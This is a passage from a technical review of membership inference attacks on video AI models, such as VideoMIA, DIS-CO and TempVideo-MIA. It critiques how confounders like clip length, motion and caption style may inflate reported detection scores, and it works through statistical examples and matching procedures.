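
These results make memorisation in *VidLeaks* more plausible, since Yuan and colleagues built InstructVideo from ModelScopeT2V. But Chen and colleagues chose the captions most likely to produce copies. The copying rate for an ordinary clip is probably much lower, and a model that copies some heavily duplicated clips may retain almost nothing specific about the rest.

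ModelScopeT2V also reproduced still images, a behavior it inherited from its image generator. When it was given prompts known to make Stable Diffusion copy images from LAION, 15.40% of its videos contained a copied image. A clip's frames could therefore have been in the training data of the image layers even if the clip was never in the video training data, and a list of the video data would not include them.

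The copy detector, SSCD, measures a narrower kind of similarity than the resemblance score in *VidLeaks*. CLIP gives a high similarity to two different beaches at sunset because they show the same kind of scene, whereas SSCD should do so only when one picture nearly copies the other. An attack can still detect memorisation too faint to count as copying, so a low SSCD score would not prove that a clip was outside the training data. But if the clips that *VidLeaks* flags most confidently contained near-copies of specific frames, a shared stock-footage style would be a poor explanation for their scores.

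*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) shows how copying develops during training. It trained the video generator CogVideoX-2b on one clip at a time, including breaking waves, a flying butterfly and a spinning top, and generated videos at several stages. The output began as generic footage, then loosely resembled the clip's subject, and finally reproduced the clip. Because the model's earlier output serves as the comparison, the clip's style and subject cannot account for the change. The intermediate stage also shows that a clip can strongly influence a model before the model reproduces any of its frames.

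## Testing whether a model remembers the order of frames

A video language model cannot play back a clip it trained on, so an attacker cannot search its output for copied frames. But the attacker can show it some frames and ask what came next. VideoMIA, which Wang and colleagues presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, is an attack of this kind. The same team retested Vid-SME but did not create *VidLeaks*. They reason that a picture or a famous character may appear in many places in the training data, whereas a model could learn the order of frames in a particular video only from that video.

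1. Sample frames from the video at a fixed rate, usually ten per minute.
2. Show the model a few frames as context, then four later frames, and ask which of the four appears earliest. A random guess is right 25% of the time.
3. Show the model context frames and a shuffled set of later frames, and ask it to sort them into the order of the video.
4. Repeat with other frames from the same video, up to 15 times in the main experiments.
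5. Score the answers, average the scores for the two tasks with equal weight, and flag the video as a member if the result is high.

The sorting score counts the pairs of frames that the model puts in the right order. If the right order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model answers 2, 1, 3, 4, it has five of the six pairs right. The picking score uses an exponential decay, which presumably gives partial credit for a frame close to the right one. The attack needs only the model's written answers, so it works on commercial models, at an estimated cost of 5 to 11 cents per video.

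Averaging the two tasks did not beat the better single task on any of the four open models with known training data. On a version of the open model MiniCPM-V fine-tuned on video, picking alone reached an AUC of 0.592 and sorting alone 0.527. On LLaVA-Video-7B, picking reached 0.540 and sorting 0.608. A model that remembered the order of a video should do well at both tasks, although sorting also requires it to return a complete list.

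### Asking for the title instead

Earlier tests measured whether a model could recognise a video. In *DIS-CO*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed models frames from a film and asked for its title. The model has to write the title itself, so it will rarely be right by luck. GPT-4o named *Frozen* in nearly 90% of tests and *Aquaman and the Lost Kingdom*, a more recent film, in fewer than 2%.

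The MovieTection benchmark has 140 frames from each of 100 films. For each film, 100 frames show key characters and 40 are "neutral" frames of landscapes, objects or minor characters. The suspected members are films from 2022 or earlier, mostly among the highest-grossing of all time. The non-members are films from 2024 or later, mostly among the highest-grossing of 2024.

Wang and colleagues object that a model can identify a film without having trained on it. Elsa from *Frozen*, for example, appears on posters, in trailers and in fan art, and there is a lot of text about her. Duarte and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, so they also gave each model a written description of every frame and discarded the frames whose film it could identify from the description. On the neutral frames, the descriptions alone separated old films from new ones with an average AUC of 0.858, compared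 with 0.930 for the pictures, so most of the separation is possible without any frame of the film. Discarding the frames that could be identified from descriptions barely changed the AUC for the pictures, which was then 0.928, but this step cannot remove the effect of what a model learned from posters and trailers.

Duarte and colleagues also found that, among films with similar audience ratings, models more often recognised those with higher box-office revenue. They suggest that popular films are more likely to be in the training data, but popular films also have more posters and trailers, from which a model could learn to recognise them. Ten volunteers recognised 19.0% of neutral frames from films they had seen and 2.3% from films they had not. This shows that neutral frames are hard to identify, but a model may have trained on far more publicity material than any of the volunteers had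 seen.

To avoid famous titles, Wang and colleagues built a second benchmark, YouTubeTection, from popular YouTube videos. They treated videos from 2022 or earlier as suspected members and those from January 2025 or later as non-members. The table gives the range of AUCs over GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open Qwen models. Vid-SME needs the model's probabilities, so they ran it only on the Qwen models.

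| Attack | MovieTection | YouTubeTection |
|---|---|---|
| DIS-CO (title from frames) | 0.60–0.65 | 0.50 |
| Title from written descriptions | 0.59–0.63 | 0.50 |
| Title from four options | 0.54–0.61 | 0.50 |
| Vid-SME | 0.52–0.53 | 0.50–0.51 |
| VideoMIA | 0.60–0.65 | 0.57–0.64 |

DIS-CO does about as well as VideoMIA on films and collapses on YouTube videos. Its AUC there is exactly 0.5000 on all six models, which is what happens when every video gets the same score. The likely reason is that the models never produced a correct title. A YouTube title is an arbitrary string of words, and a model could have trained on a video without being able to reproduce it. The collapse shows that the title test is useless for such videos, but it doesn't show how much of DIS-CO's success on films came from publicity. (The multiple-choice test also scored exactly 0.5000 six times, although lucky guesses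 should make its scores vary a little.)

DIS-CO's scores on films in the retest are also far below the original ones, which averaged 0.93 on neutral frames and 0.99 on frames with key characters. Duarte and colleagues pooled many frames to score each whole film, and the retest may have used less material per film. The retest also split the films at each model's own cut-off date, which was June 2024 for GPT-4o, so films from early 2024 would move from the non-members to the suspected members.

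### What the clips are

The other two benchmarks use open models whose training data is partly public. Each has 520 members and 520 non-members.

| Benchmark | Members | Non-members | Sampling and resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoInstruct / Video-MME | clips from VideoInstruct-100K | YouTube videos from Video-MME | 10 frames a minute, 1280 × 720 |
| LLaVA-178K / Video-MME | clips from LLaVA-Video-178K | YouTube videos from Video-MME | 10 frames a minute, 1280 × 720 |
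| MovieTection | films from before the model's cut-off | later films | 1 frame a minute, 1126 × 512 |
| YouTubeTection | popular videos, 2022 or earlier | videos from January 2025 or later | 10 frames a minute, 1280 × 720 |

VideoInstruct-100K contains 100,000 video and instruction pairs made for *Video-ChatGPT* (2023). According to *Valley* (2023), its videos come from ActivityNet, a collection focused on human activities. The clips that Li, Yu and Wang used from it averaged 117 seconds. *LLaVA-Video* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) limits its 178,510 videos to three minutes each, and they total about 2,000 hours, so the average is 40 seconds. The non-members are much longer. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) contains 900 videos that run from 11 seconds to an hour and average 17 minutes.

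Length alone should separate the LLaVA-178K set from Video-MME quite well. Video-MME (Fu et al.) has 900 videos, divided equally into short ones under 2 minutes, medium ones of 4 to 15 minutes and long ones of 30 to 60 minutes. If the non-members are a random sample of these, a rule that guesses "member" for anything under 3 minutes would be right about every member and two thirds of the non-members, for an AUC of 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.83. Choosing short videos first would not close the gap, because there are only 300 of them. If the 520 non-members are separate, uncut videos, at least 220 of them last 4 minutes or more, and the rule's AUC is at least 0.71.

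The model never receives the length, and a fixed sampling rate avoids Vid-SME's problem of frames being further apart in long videos. Length can still affect the score. At this rate, a 40-second clip yields six or seven frames, while a 17-minute video yields about 170. One picking question with three context frames needs seven, so repeated questions about the short clip must reuse the same few frames. Long videos also differ in kind from short ones. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B, which VideoMIA also tested, answered 61.7% of Fu and colleagues' questions correctly on short videos, 50.1% on medium ones and 44.3% on long ones. The benchmark and questions differ from VideoMIA's, but the drop occurs entirely among videos that VideoMIA treats as non-members.

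Motion and editing probably differ as well. Zhang and colleagues chose dynamic videos, sorting candidates by views, requiring more than two scenes, and excluding videos that are mostly slides. Video-MME covers six broad kinds of YouTube content, including educational videos and sports.

In YouTubeTection, the confounders are date and popularity rather than source. The selection favours videos with many views, and older videos have had years longer to collect them. A video that still ranks highly after several years may differ from a recent hit in subject or style. Upload date can also correlate with length, since *Web Video in Numbers* (2017) found that YouTube videos had become longer over the years. YouTubeTection sorts its videos into three length classes, but older and newer videos can still differ in length within a class such as 5 to 20 minutes. The date shift resembles the one in text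 benchmarks such as WikiMIA, although a frame seldom shows its date as clearly as a sentence does. For the commercial models, the older videos are only presumed to be in the training data.

### Ordering frames of an unseen clip

Wang and colleagues write that their tasks "cannot be solved without training exposure". Before language models, researchers used the same tasks to teach networks about motion, and their findings about how to make the tasks solvable cast doubt on this claim.

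Lee, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Sorting Sequences*, trained a network to sort up to four shuffled frames. They point out that a person can often do this for an unfamiliar clip by knowing how people move. They found sorting nearly impossible in static parts of a video, so they used optical flow to pick frames with a lot of movement. *Shuffle and Learn* (2016) sampled from high-motion stretches for the same reason. Lee, Huang and colleagues also shifted the frames slightly, because a network could otherwise sort them by lining them up.

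If the context frames show a train entering a station from the left and four later frames show it further and further to the right, anyone can sort the later frames without having seen the clip. Frames of a lecturer standing at a desk give almost no clues to their order. A music video with a cut every two seconds has plenty of movement, but frames six seconds apart may show unrelated shots. Steady movement in one direction makes the task easiest, so if members contain more of it than non-members, the attack will score above 0.5 on a model that memorised nothing. VideoMIA's AUC improves with more context frames, but this fits either explanation equally well, because extra frames also make the direction of movement clearer.

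Recent models can order frames they have not trained on. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used new clips of stacked blocks, generated in a physics simulator. Models saw the first eight frames and chose the correct last eight from four options, where the wrong options included the same frames reversed or scrambled. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can't have trained on these clips, was right 69.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 80% for people. The same model scored 30% on another task, choosing what came before or after an action in a video of everyday activity.

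*ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) asked models to watch a real video of a physical event and then put later frames in order. GPT-5.5 ordered three frames correctly 72% of the time and four frames 40.5% of the time. Guessing would give 16.7% and 4.2%. The videos come from the open web, so some may have been in GPT-5.5's training data. The paper also found that models often sort by a steady visual change, such as how much of the scene has moved, even when the true order is different. This shortcut gives the right answer whenever the change really is steady.

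Many smaller open models are near chance on such tests, and this is the best defence of VideoMIA's results on open models. On the picking task, its four open models were right on 24.1% to 27.8% of questions about non-members and 32.5% to 35.6% about members. Wang and colleagues conclude from the near-chance scores on non-members that general knowledge cannot solve the task. But those scores come from long, varied YouTube videos and do not show how the models would do on unseen short clips of people exercising or cooking. Running the member clips through a model that did not train on them would answer this, because the clips would be identical.

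For films, VideoMIA may also depend on the same outside knowledge as DIS-CO. MovieTection's frames are a minute apart, so several frames will usually come from different scenes, and a model that recognises the film might sort them from a plot summary. In *HAVEN*, Shi and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort shuffled shots with and without a written account of the video. The rank correlation with the true order, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, was 0.28 without the account and 0.46 with it. YouTube videos are less likely to have plot summaries, so VideoMIA's scores on them are harder to explain this way.

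### Three checks for bias

Wang and colleagues recognise that the sets may differ, so they first check whether a blind classifier can tell members from non-members using the average of each video's frame embeddings. Its accuracy was 0.529 on the VideoInstruct set and 0.557 on the LLaVA-178K set, which they take as close to chance.

Averaging over frames removes most of the information this attack needs. The average stays the same if the frames are shuffled, and it does not capture the video's length, how steadily things move or how often the editor cuts. A slow pan across a room and a rapid series of shots of the same room could have nearly the same average. The classifier can therefore fail even when video length separates the sets with an AUC above 0.7.

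Their second check has the same limitation. They selected members and non-members with similar average embeddings until the classifier performed at chance, and the attack's AUC fell by only 0.005 to 0.010. This is good evidence that the overall look of the videos does not explain the result, but they did not match the videos on length or motion. The figures also come from a version that adds MaxRényi-K%, the image attack that responded to differences between images on VL-MIA, so they do not measure the frame-ordering score on its own.

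The third check kept only the questions that were hardest for GPT-4o when it was given written descriptions instead of the frames. VideoMIA's AUC rose by at most 0.0024. This check removes questions that can be answered from a good description, such as one showing an empty plate after a meal. It would not remove the train example, because four descriptions of a train in a station may be almost identical. In the simulator test, replacing the frames with captions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 69.6% to 45.1%. In Shi and Zhang's sorting test, a language model given text instead of pictures had a rank correlation of 0.02.

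Vid-SME's AUC was low across all the new sets, not just on the LLaVA-NeXT-Video models, ranging from 0.497 to 0.579. VideoMIA's lead over it is small on some models. On LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, VideoMIA scored 0.561 and Vid-SME scored 0.550. That gap is smaller than the standard error of a single AUC with 520 clips in each set, which is about 0.018.

VideoMIA's true positive rates are more impressive than its AUCs. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 18% to 24% of members on the open models, while normally distributed scores with the same AUCs would identify only 8% or 9%. Some member clips must therefore get unusually high scores, and these clips are worth examining. If they have the steadiest movement, motion is a more likely explanation than memory.

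### Averaging over a hundred clips

A rights holder usually has many clips, so Wang and colleagues also averaged the attack score over groups of 30 or 100 videos. They report nearly perfect separation of members from non-members with groups of 100. As with groups of images, averaging makes a consistent difference in scores easier to detect, whether it comes from memorisation or a confounder.

Assume that the scores of members and non-members are normal with the same spread, that d is the gap between their averages in standard deviations, and that the clips in a group are independent. Then

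AUC for single clips = Φ(d / √2)

AUC for averages over K clips = Φ(√K × d / √2)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random scores, and their difference has twice the variance of one. For a single-clip AUC of 0.58, the steps are:

1. Φ(0.202) = 0.58, so d = 0.202 × 1.414 = 0.286.
2. Averaging over 30 clips leaves the gap between the two averages unchanged but divides the spread by √30, or 5.48. The gap is now 0.286 × 5.48 = 1.56 standard deviations.
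3. The AUC is Φ(1.56 / 1.414) = Φ(1.11) = 0.87.
4. With 100 clips the spread shrinks tenfold, the gap is 2.86 standard deviations, and the AUC is Φ(2.02) = 0.98.

The same formulas make the blind classifier's result look less reassuring. With equal groups and the best threshold, accuracy is Φ(d / 2), so an accuracy of 0.557 means d = 0.286, the same gap as an AUC of 0.58. (The paper labels these figures as accuracy in one place and AUC in another. The conversion takes them as accuracy.)

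| Score | Single clips (AUC) | Averages over 30 | Averages over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with an AUC of 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Blind classifier, LLaVA-178K set | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Blind classifier, VideoInstruct set | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

On groups of 100 clips from the LLaVA-178K set, a classifier that never uses the model should separate members from non-members almost perfectly, using only the average look of the frames. The real figures will differ somewhat because the attack's scores are not normally distributed. A set of 520 clips also contains only five separate groups of 100, so a nearly perfect result describes those particular clips more than groups in general.

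A rights holder who relies on this test risks making a false accusation. Suppose the AUC of 0.58 comes entirely from steadier movement, and an auditor sets the threshold so that only 5% of groups of 100 Video-MME clips exceed it. A studio then submits 100 clips that move as steadily as the member set but were never in the training data. On average, such a group scores 2.86 standard deviations above the mean of the Video-MME groups, and the threshold is 1.64 above that mean, so the test would flag the studio's clips with a probability of Φ(2.86 − 1.64), or about 89%.

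## A duration-matched test with motion and length as features

VideoMIA did not match its members and non-members in length or motion. Song and colleagues tried to deal with both in TempVideo-MIA, an attack on video language models that they released in April 2026. They chose members and non-members of similar length, and also gave the attack each clip's length and amount of motion. It reached an AUC of 0.68 on single clips. Matching the lengths helped control for length, although they document the matching only loosely. Giving the attack each clip's motion did not control for motion, because the classifier can use any difference in motion between members and non-members as a clue to membership.

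### Captions at two temperatures

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls the conversion:

P_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

Here z_j is the score of token j and T is the temperature. Close to temperature 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, so the model gives the same answer every time. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, so the answers vary.

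*Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li et al., 2025) uses temperature to infer whether an example was in the training data of a model that answers questions about images. Training raises the scores of the tokens in the training answer. In the paper's worked example, raising the temperature lowers the probability of the correct next token from 0.93 to 0.17 for a member, but only from 0.29 to 0.13 for a non-member, because several tokens have similar scores to begin with. As the temperature rises, the model's answers should therefore move further from the original answer for members than for non-members. An attacker who can't see the probabilities can still compare the written answers with the original one.

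TempVideo-MIA applies this idea to video:

1. Ask the model to describe the clip in detail, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.8.
2. Convert both captions and the clip's reference text into CLIP embeddings. The reference text is the text that accompanies the clip in its dataset.
3. Measure how similar each caption is to the reference text, and subtract the similarity at 0.8 from the similarity at 0.
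4. Estimate the clip's motion with SpyNet, a network that computes optical flow, and record its length.
5. Combine these measurements into six features and pass them to a classifier that has learned from clips whose membership is known.

Song and colleagues include motion and length as features because captions of long or fast-moving clips tend to vary more, whether or not the model trained on those clips.

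### The six features

| Feature | Formula | Depends on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity at temperature 0 | cos(caption at 0, reference text) | yes |
| Temperature drop | similarity at 0 − similarity at 0.8 | yes |
| Motion | log(1 + flow) | no |
| Length | log(1 + duration) | no |
| Motion interaction | log(1 + flow) × temperature drop | yes |
| Length interaction | log(1 + duration) × temperature drop | yes |

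Flow is the average size of the movement between frames. The logarithms keep extreme clips from dominating. A three-minute clip is 18 times as long as a ten-second one, but its length feature is only about twice as large (5.20 versus 2.40, with durations in seconds).

An interaction term lets the classifier give the same temperature drop a different weight on different clips. Take a still clip with a flow of 1 and a lively one with a flow of 9, and suppose that both have a drop of 0.10. Suppose also that a logistic regression has learned a weight of 10 for the drop and −3 for the motion interaction. (These numbers are made up, and the example skips the rescaling that Song and colleagues apply to each feature.)

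| Clip | Motion feature | Interaction | Contribution to the membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | log 2 = 0.69 | 0.069 | 10 × 0.10 − 3 × 0.069 = 0.79 |
| Lively | log 10 = 2.30 | 0.230 | 10 × 0.10 − 3 × 0.230 = 0.31 |

With the interaction, the drop adds much less to the score of the lively clip, where captions tend to drift anyway, than the 1.0 it would otherwise add to the score of either clip.

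The weight could also be positive. Song and colleagues write that a large drop may be less surprising on a difficult video, but that a membership-like response on such a video may be especially informative. Their reasoning therefore fits either sign, and they do not report the weights their classifiers learned. A negative weight, as expected from the first argument, would have been some evidence that the features work as intended.

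The interactions also let motion influence the score directly. Suppose the average drop is 0.05 in both sets, so the temperature signal carries no information about membership, but the average motion feature is 2.0 for members and 1.5 for non-members. If drop and motion are unrelated within each set, the motion interaction averages 0.100 for members and 0.075 for non-members. The classifier can then separate the sets slightly using a feature that appears to measure the model's behaviour.

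### Seven hundred clips

The target was a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Video. Its model card, LMMs-Lab's *LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2-Video-Only*, lists LLaVA-Video-178K as the only training dataset, which makes the model a better target than the main LLaVA-Video model, which was trained on a wider mix of data. Song and colleagues took 350 members from LLaVA-Video-178K and 350 non-members from the Video-ChatGPT dataset.

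The clips in LLaVA-Video-178K are much shorter on average, so without matching, length alone would have separated the two sets fairly well.

Song and colleagues say in their introduction that they sampled the clips to give the two sets comparable length distributions. When describing the experiment, they say they drew the members at random. Both can be true if they drew the members first and then picked non-members to match their lengths, but they don't describe the procedure or report the resulting lengths.

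The details of the matching matter because length is still one of the classifier's inputs. Suppose every member lasts 40 seconds, while half of the non-members last 10 seconds and the other half last 70. The average durations are equal, but a classifier could learn to guess "member" only for durations between 20 and 60 seconds and never be wrong. Song and colleagues' results suggest that nothing this extreme happened, because logistic regression, which can't learn such a rule from the length feature alone, did about as well as a random forest, which can.

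In each of 100 runs, Song and colleagues randomly split the 700 clips into training and test sets, then trained and tested four kinds of classifier. Logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine each had an average AUC of 0.67, and a small neural network had 0.68. Accuracy was 0.62 for logistic regression and 0.63 for the others, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The AUC varied by about 0.02 from run to run, which rules out a lucky split. Chance in the choice of clips is also unlikely to explain the result, which is 0.18 above chance, because the standard error with 350 clips in each set is about 0.02. But all 100 runs use the same 700 clips, so if the members in this sample have more motion than the non-members, they will have more in nearly every split. Song and colleagues take the agreement between the four classifiers as a sign of a stable membership cue, but the same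 objection applies because all four received the same six features.

### A higher score than the original method

The result looks surprisingly strong next to the image experiments that inspired it. Hu and colleagues trained their own models and randomly split one dataset into members and non-members, so the sets differed only by chance. When they compared 1,000 members with 1,000 non-members using the similarity between the model's answer and the original answer, the AUC was 0.567. They concluded that single items give too weak a signal and moved on to groups of items.

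Song and colleagues ask for detailed descriptions, the type of request on which Hu and colleagues' attacks did worst. They suggest that a detailed description leaves little room for variation, so a good model gets close to the original text even for an image it has not seen. Using only the temperature drop, they had an AUC of 0.64 for groups of 20 images, 0.76 for groups of 60 and 0.83 for groups of 100. Applying the formula for averages over K clips in reverse gives an AUC of about 0.53 or 0.54 for a single image in each case.

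Hu and colleagues' stronger attack used many temperatures and a classifier that learned from a second model trained for the purpose. On detailed descriptions, its accuracy corresponds to a single-image AUC of roughly 0.58 with text embeddings, which Song and colleagues also use, and about 0.63 with counts of shared word pairs. Hu and colleagues think word pairs work better because training affects the choice between synonyms more than the meaning of the answer.

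TempVideo-MIA reached 0.68 on single clips with embeddings and only two temperatures, 0 and 0.8. Hu and colleagues used a wider gap for the drop, from 0.1 to 1.6, and found that wider gaps generally work better. The video model may have memorised more. LLaVA-Video-178K contains questions and answers as well as captions, so the model may have trained on the same clip several times in a single pass over the data. But the unusually high score could also come from differences between the two datasets, which Hu and colleagues removed by dividing their data randomly.

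### Why an input is not a control

Song and colleagues argue that their result shows leakage "even after removing several easy explanations for response variability". They name motion and duration as confounders that their features account for. They handled motion only by measuring it and giving it to the classifier.

The idea probably comes from regression, where adding a covariate is a standard way to control for it. A medical researcher testing whether a drug lowers blood pressure can include the patients' ages in the model, then read the drug's coefficient and ignore the one for age. An attack, however, is judged by its AUC, which measures how well all six features together separate the two sets, so whatever motion contributes counts as success at detecting membership.

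Researchers who predict traits from brain scans have run into the same problem. In *Confounds in neuroimaging*, Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) trained a model that explained 53.6% of the variation in people's grip strength from their scans. Men in the sample were much stronger than women, and the scans also predicted sex with an AUC of 0.982. After they corrected for sex, the model explained only 7.5% of the variation. Adding each person's sex as an input would probably have improved the predictions while revealing even less about how the brain contributes to strength, so they warn against using confounders as features.

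Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, tested the use of a confounder as a model input. They trained models on samples in which the confounder was associated with the quantity to predict, then tested them on samples in which it was not. One experiment predicted a cognitive score with sex as the confounder, and the other predicted age with scanning site as the confounder. Across both datasets, models that received the confounder as an input were less accurate than models that made no adjustment for it. Rao and colleagues explain that a confounder used as an input can model the target "in an unrestricted manner".

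It is reasonable to include motion because the classifier could learn how large a temperature drop to expect at each level of motion and treat only a larger drop as evidence of membership. A negative weight on motion would do roughly that. But the same weight also absorbs any difference in motion between the two datasets, and training doesn't separate the two effects. If members and non-members had the same distribution of motion, the weight would only adjust for the expected drop.

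The differences don't have to be large to produce a score like this one. If the model memorised nothing and the features are independent and normally distributed, the combined gap between the two sets is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps in each feature.

| Gap in motion (standard deviations) | Gap in length | Gap in similarity to the reference text | Combined gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
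| 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

In the last row, motion alone would give an AUC of 0.62 and length alone 0.54, and neither would look alarming.

Song and colleagues do not report the motion in either set, but there are reasons to expect a difference. LLaVA-Video-178K favours dynamic videos with several scenes, and each cut between scenes can inflate the optical flow. The non-members show people doing everyday activities and sports, and some mostly show one person talking to the camera. However, the dataset they come from also contains footage such as dodgeball matches, so the gap could be small or go the other way.

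### The comparisons that are missing

*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a check called prediction from confound, which amounts to a blind baseline that receives only the suspected confounder. For example, patients often move more in a brain scanner than healthy volunteers, so the check would predict the diagnosis from head movement alone. Song and colleagues had already computed everything needed for the equivalent check, a classifier that receives only log(1 + flow) and log(1 + duration).

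An AUC of 0.50 from this classifier would have been good evidence that motion and length, at least as measured, do not explain the result. An AUC of 0.67 would have meant that the captions add almost nothing. A score in between is easy to misread because AUCs are not additive. If motion and length scored 0.60, the caption features would need to score 0.65 on their own for a combined AUC of 0.68, under the same assumptions as in the table. The captions could therefore account for most of the result even if motion and length contributed noticeably.

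Chyzhyk and colleagues also propose testing a predictor only on a subset of the data in which the confounder and the label are unrelated. Here that would be a test set whose members and non-members have the same distribution of motion. The classifier could still learn to use motion during training, but this would not help it on the test set. They caution that if the confounder and the label are too closely related, the procedure keeps choosing the same few items.

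The other missing comparison is an ablation, which removes features one at a time and measures the effect on the score. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run one. The most useful version would keep only the similarity and the temperature drop, because neither contains the clip's motion or length directly. If the AUC stayed near 0.68, motion and length would matter little as inputs. If it fell, the cause would be unclear, because motion and length might have helped the classifier either interpret the temperature signal, as intended, or recognise the dataset. Li, Yu and Wang's test of Vid-SME with fixed parameters had the same ambiguity.

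### Reference texts from two sources

The captions could be a bigger problem than motion, because four of the six features depend on the reference text, and the reference texts for the two sets came from different processes.

| | Members: LLaVA-Video-178K | Non-members: Video-ChatGPT dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the texts | GPT-4o | human annotators for about 30% of the data, a chain of models for about 70% |
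| What the writer worked from | frames, one per second | the video and an older caption (people), or descriptions of key frames and an older caption (models) |
| Final form | captions and question-answer pairs | question-answer pairs that GPT-3.5 wrote from the longer descriptions |

In *Video Instruction Tuning with Synthetic Data*, which introduced LLaVA-Video, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to build each video description in three levels. GPT-4o described short stretches of the video, summarised them as the video went on, and then described the whole video.

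The Video-ChatGPT dataset began with short captions from ActivityNet. According to *Video-ChatGPT*, annotators expanded some of them with details such as clothing, setting and the order of events. For the others, one model captioned key frames, another described the objects in them, and a third produced tags used to filter out doubtful captions. GPT-3.5 then merged what was left into one description. It works only with text, so it never saw the video. Its additions are sometimes more enthusiastic than informative. For example, it turned a three-sentence note about a dodgeball video into a long paragraph that praises the players' agility and precision.

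The target model learned to write captions from GPT-4o's descriptions, so it will tend to describe any video in a similar way. Its caption for a member will probably be close to the reference text because GPT-4o wrote that text too. Its caption for a non-member could be just as accurate but have less in common with a reference text written by a person or GPT-3.5. The similarity at temperature 0 would then be higher for members even if the model had memorised none of them. If Zhang and colleagues had captioned a few hundred extra videos with GPT-4o and left them out of training, those videos would probably score about as high as the members.

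Subtracting the similarity at the higher temperature does not remove this effect. If the reference text is written in the model's usual style, the caption at temperature 0 will already be close to it, and random variation will tend to move the caption away. If the reference text has a different style, random variation is about as likely to bring the caption closer as to move it further away. In an invented example, the similarity might fall from 0.90 to 0.84 for members and from 0.75 to 0.73 for non-members. The attack would treat the larger drop for members as a sign of memorisation, but the style of the reference text would have caused it.

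CLIP may increase the influence of style. Its standard text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, roughly 55 words, and detailed video descriptions are usually longer. Song and colleagues don't explain how they handled longer texts. If they truncated these texts, the features depend mostly on how a description begins, and opening phrases are among the most formulaic parts of machine-written captions.

The two sets may also use different kinds of reference text. Song and colleagues use the text paired with each clip in its dataset, but much of the Video-ChatGPT data consists of answers to narrow questions. In one example, the question is about a bagpipe player's appearance, and the answer mentions his black shirt and the television behind him. A detailed description of the whole clip would not be very similar to that answer. LLaVA-Video-178K also contains question-answer pairs, and Song and colleagues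 do not say whether they kept only descriptions from either dataset.

This would be a serious problem in a real audit, where a film studio would have to supply its own reference texts. If GPT-4o wrote the texts, the studio's clips would look more like members than if an employee wrote the texts, even with the same model and clips.

An evaluator could give both sets new reference texts from a single captioning model, as *VidLeaks* did for its prompts. This would remove most of the difference in style, but it would probably also weaken any real signal, because the model did not train on the new texts. One of Hu and colleagues' attacks uses no reference texts. It prompts the model to describe the same image several times and measures how similar the descriptions are. The reference texts can't affect that score, but how hard the image is to describe still can. A blind classifier given only the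 reference texts would show how easy the two sources are to tell apart, without querying the model.

### What Song and colleagues say remains

Song and colleagues call their study preliminary. They write that matching on duration "mitigates one obvious shortcut", but that the datasets may still differ in domain composition, caption style and the distribution of content. They also tested only one model on one task. These caveats are more accurate than their claim to have removed the easy explanations. The members come from a mixture of ten video collections, including cooking videos and first-person recordings, while the non-members all come from ActivityNet. Length matching may have changed this mixture, because clips of a given length are more common in some of the ten collections than in others.

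ActivityNet is also one of the ten collections in LLaVA-Video-178K, so the model may have trained on some of the videos that serve as non-members. Song and colleagues describe the Video-ChatGPT data as disjoint from the training data but do not explain how they checked. Their definition counts a clip as a member if the model trained on the same video with a different text. Any overlap would make members and non-members more alike and lower the AUC, which would hide memorisation, whereas differences in motion and caption style could look like it. Comparing the video identifiers in the two datasets would show how many clips overlap.

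## Matching step by step, with numbers

Song and colleagues matched their clips on length but did not publish the procedure or the resulting lengths. Statisticians have well-tested methods for matching, because medical and social researchers often compare treated and untreated people without having assigned the treatment themselves. In a membership inference attack, membership corresponds to the treatment and the attack score to the outcome.

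Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, divides matching into four steps: choose the covariates and a measure of closeness, match, check that the groups look alike, and only then analyse the outcome. An evaluator may repeat the first three steps as often as necessary, but without using the attack scores. Otherwise they could keep rematching until the attack looked as good or as bad as they wanted.

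Stuart advises including any covariate that may be related to both the treatment and the outcome, because leaving out a confounder usually does more harm than including an unnecessary one. The exception is anything the treatment may have changed, such as the target model's loss or the length of its captions, since training on a clip may affect both. Matching on them could remove part of the memorisation that the attack is supposed to detect.

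### Duration first, then motion

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 1,000 member clips and 1,000 non-member clips, sorts them into four duration bins, and randomly drops clips from the larger set in each bin until both sets have the same number in that bin.

| Duration | Members | Non-members | Kept from each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 15 s | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 15–30 s | 300 | 200 | 200 |
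| 30–60 s | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| over 60 s | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

Suppose also that 70% of members and 40% of non-members are high-motion in every bin. The shortest bin has 70 high-motion and 30 low-motion members, against 40 high-motion and 60 low-motion non-members. Keeping the smaller count of each kind leaves 40 high-motion and 30 low-motion clips, or 70 per set. The other bins also keep 70% of their clips, so 420 of the 600 clips per set remain.

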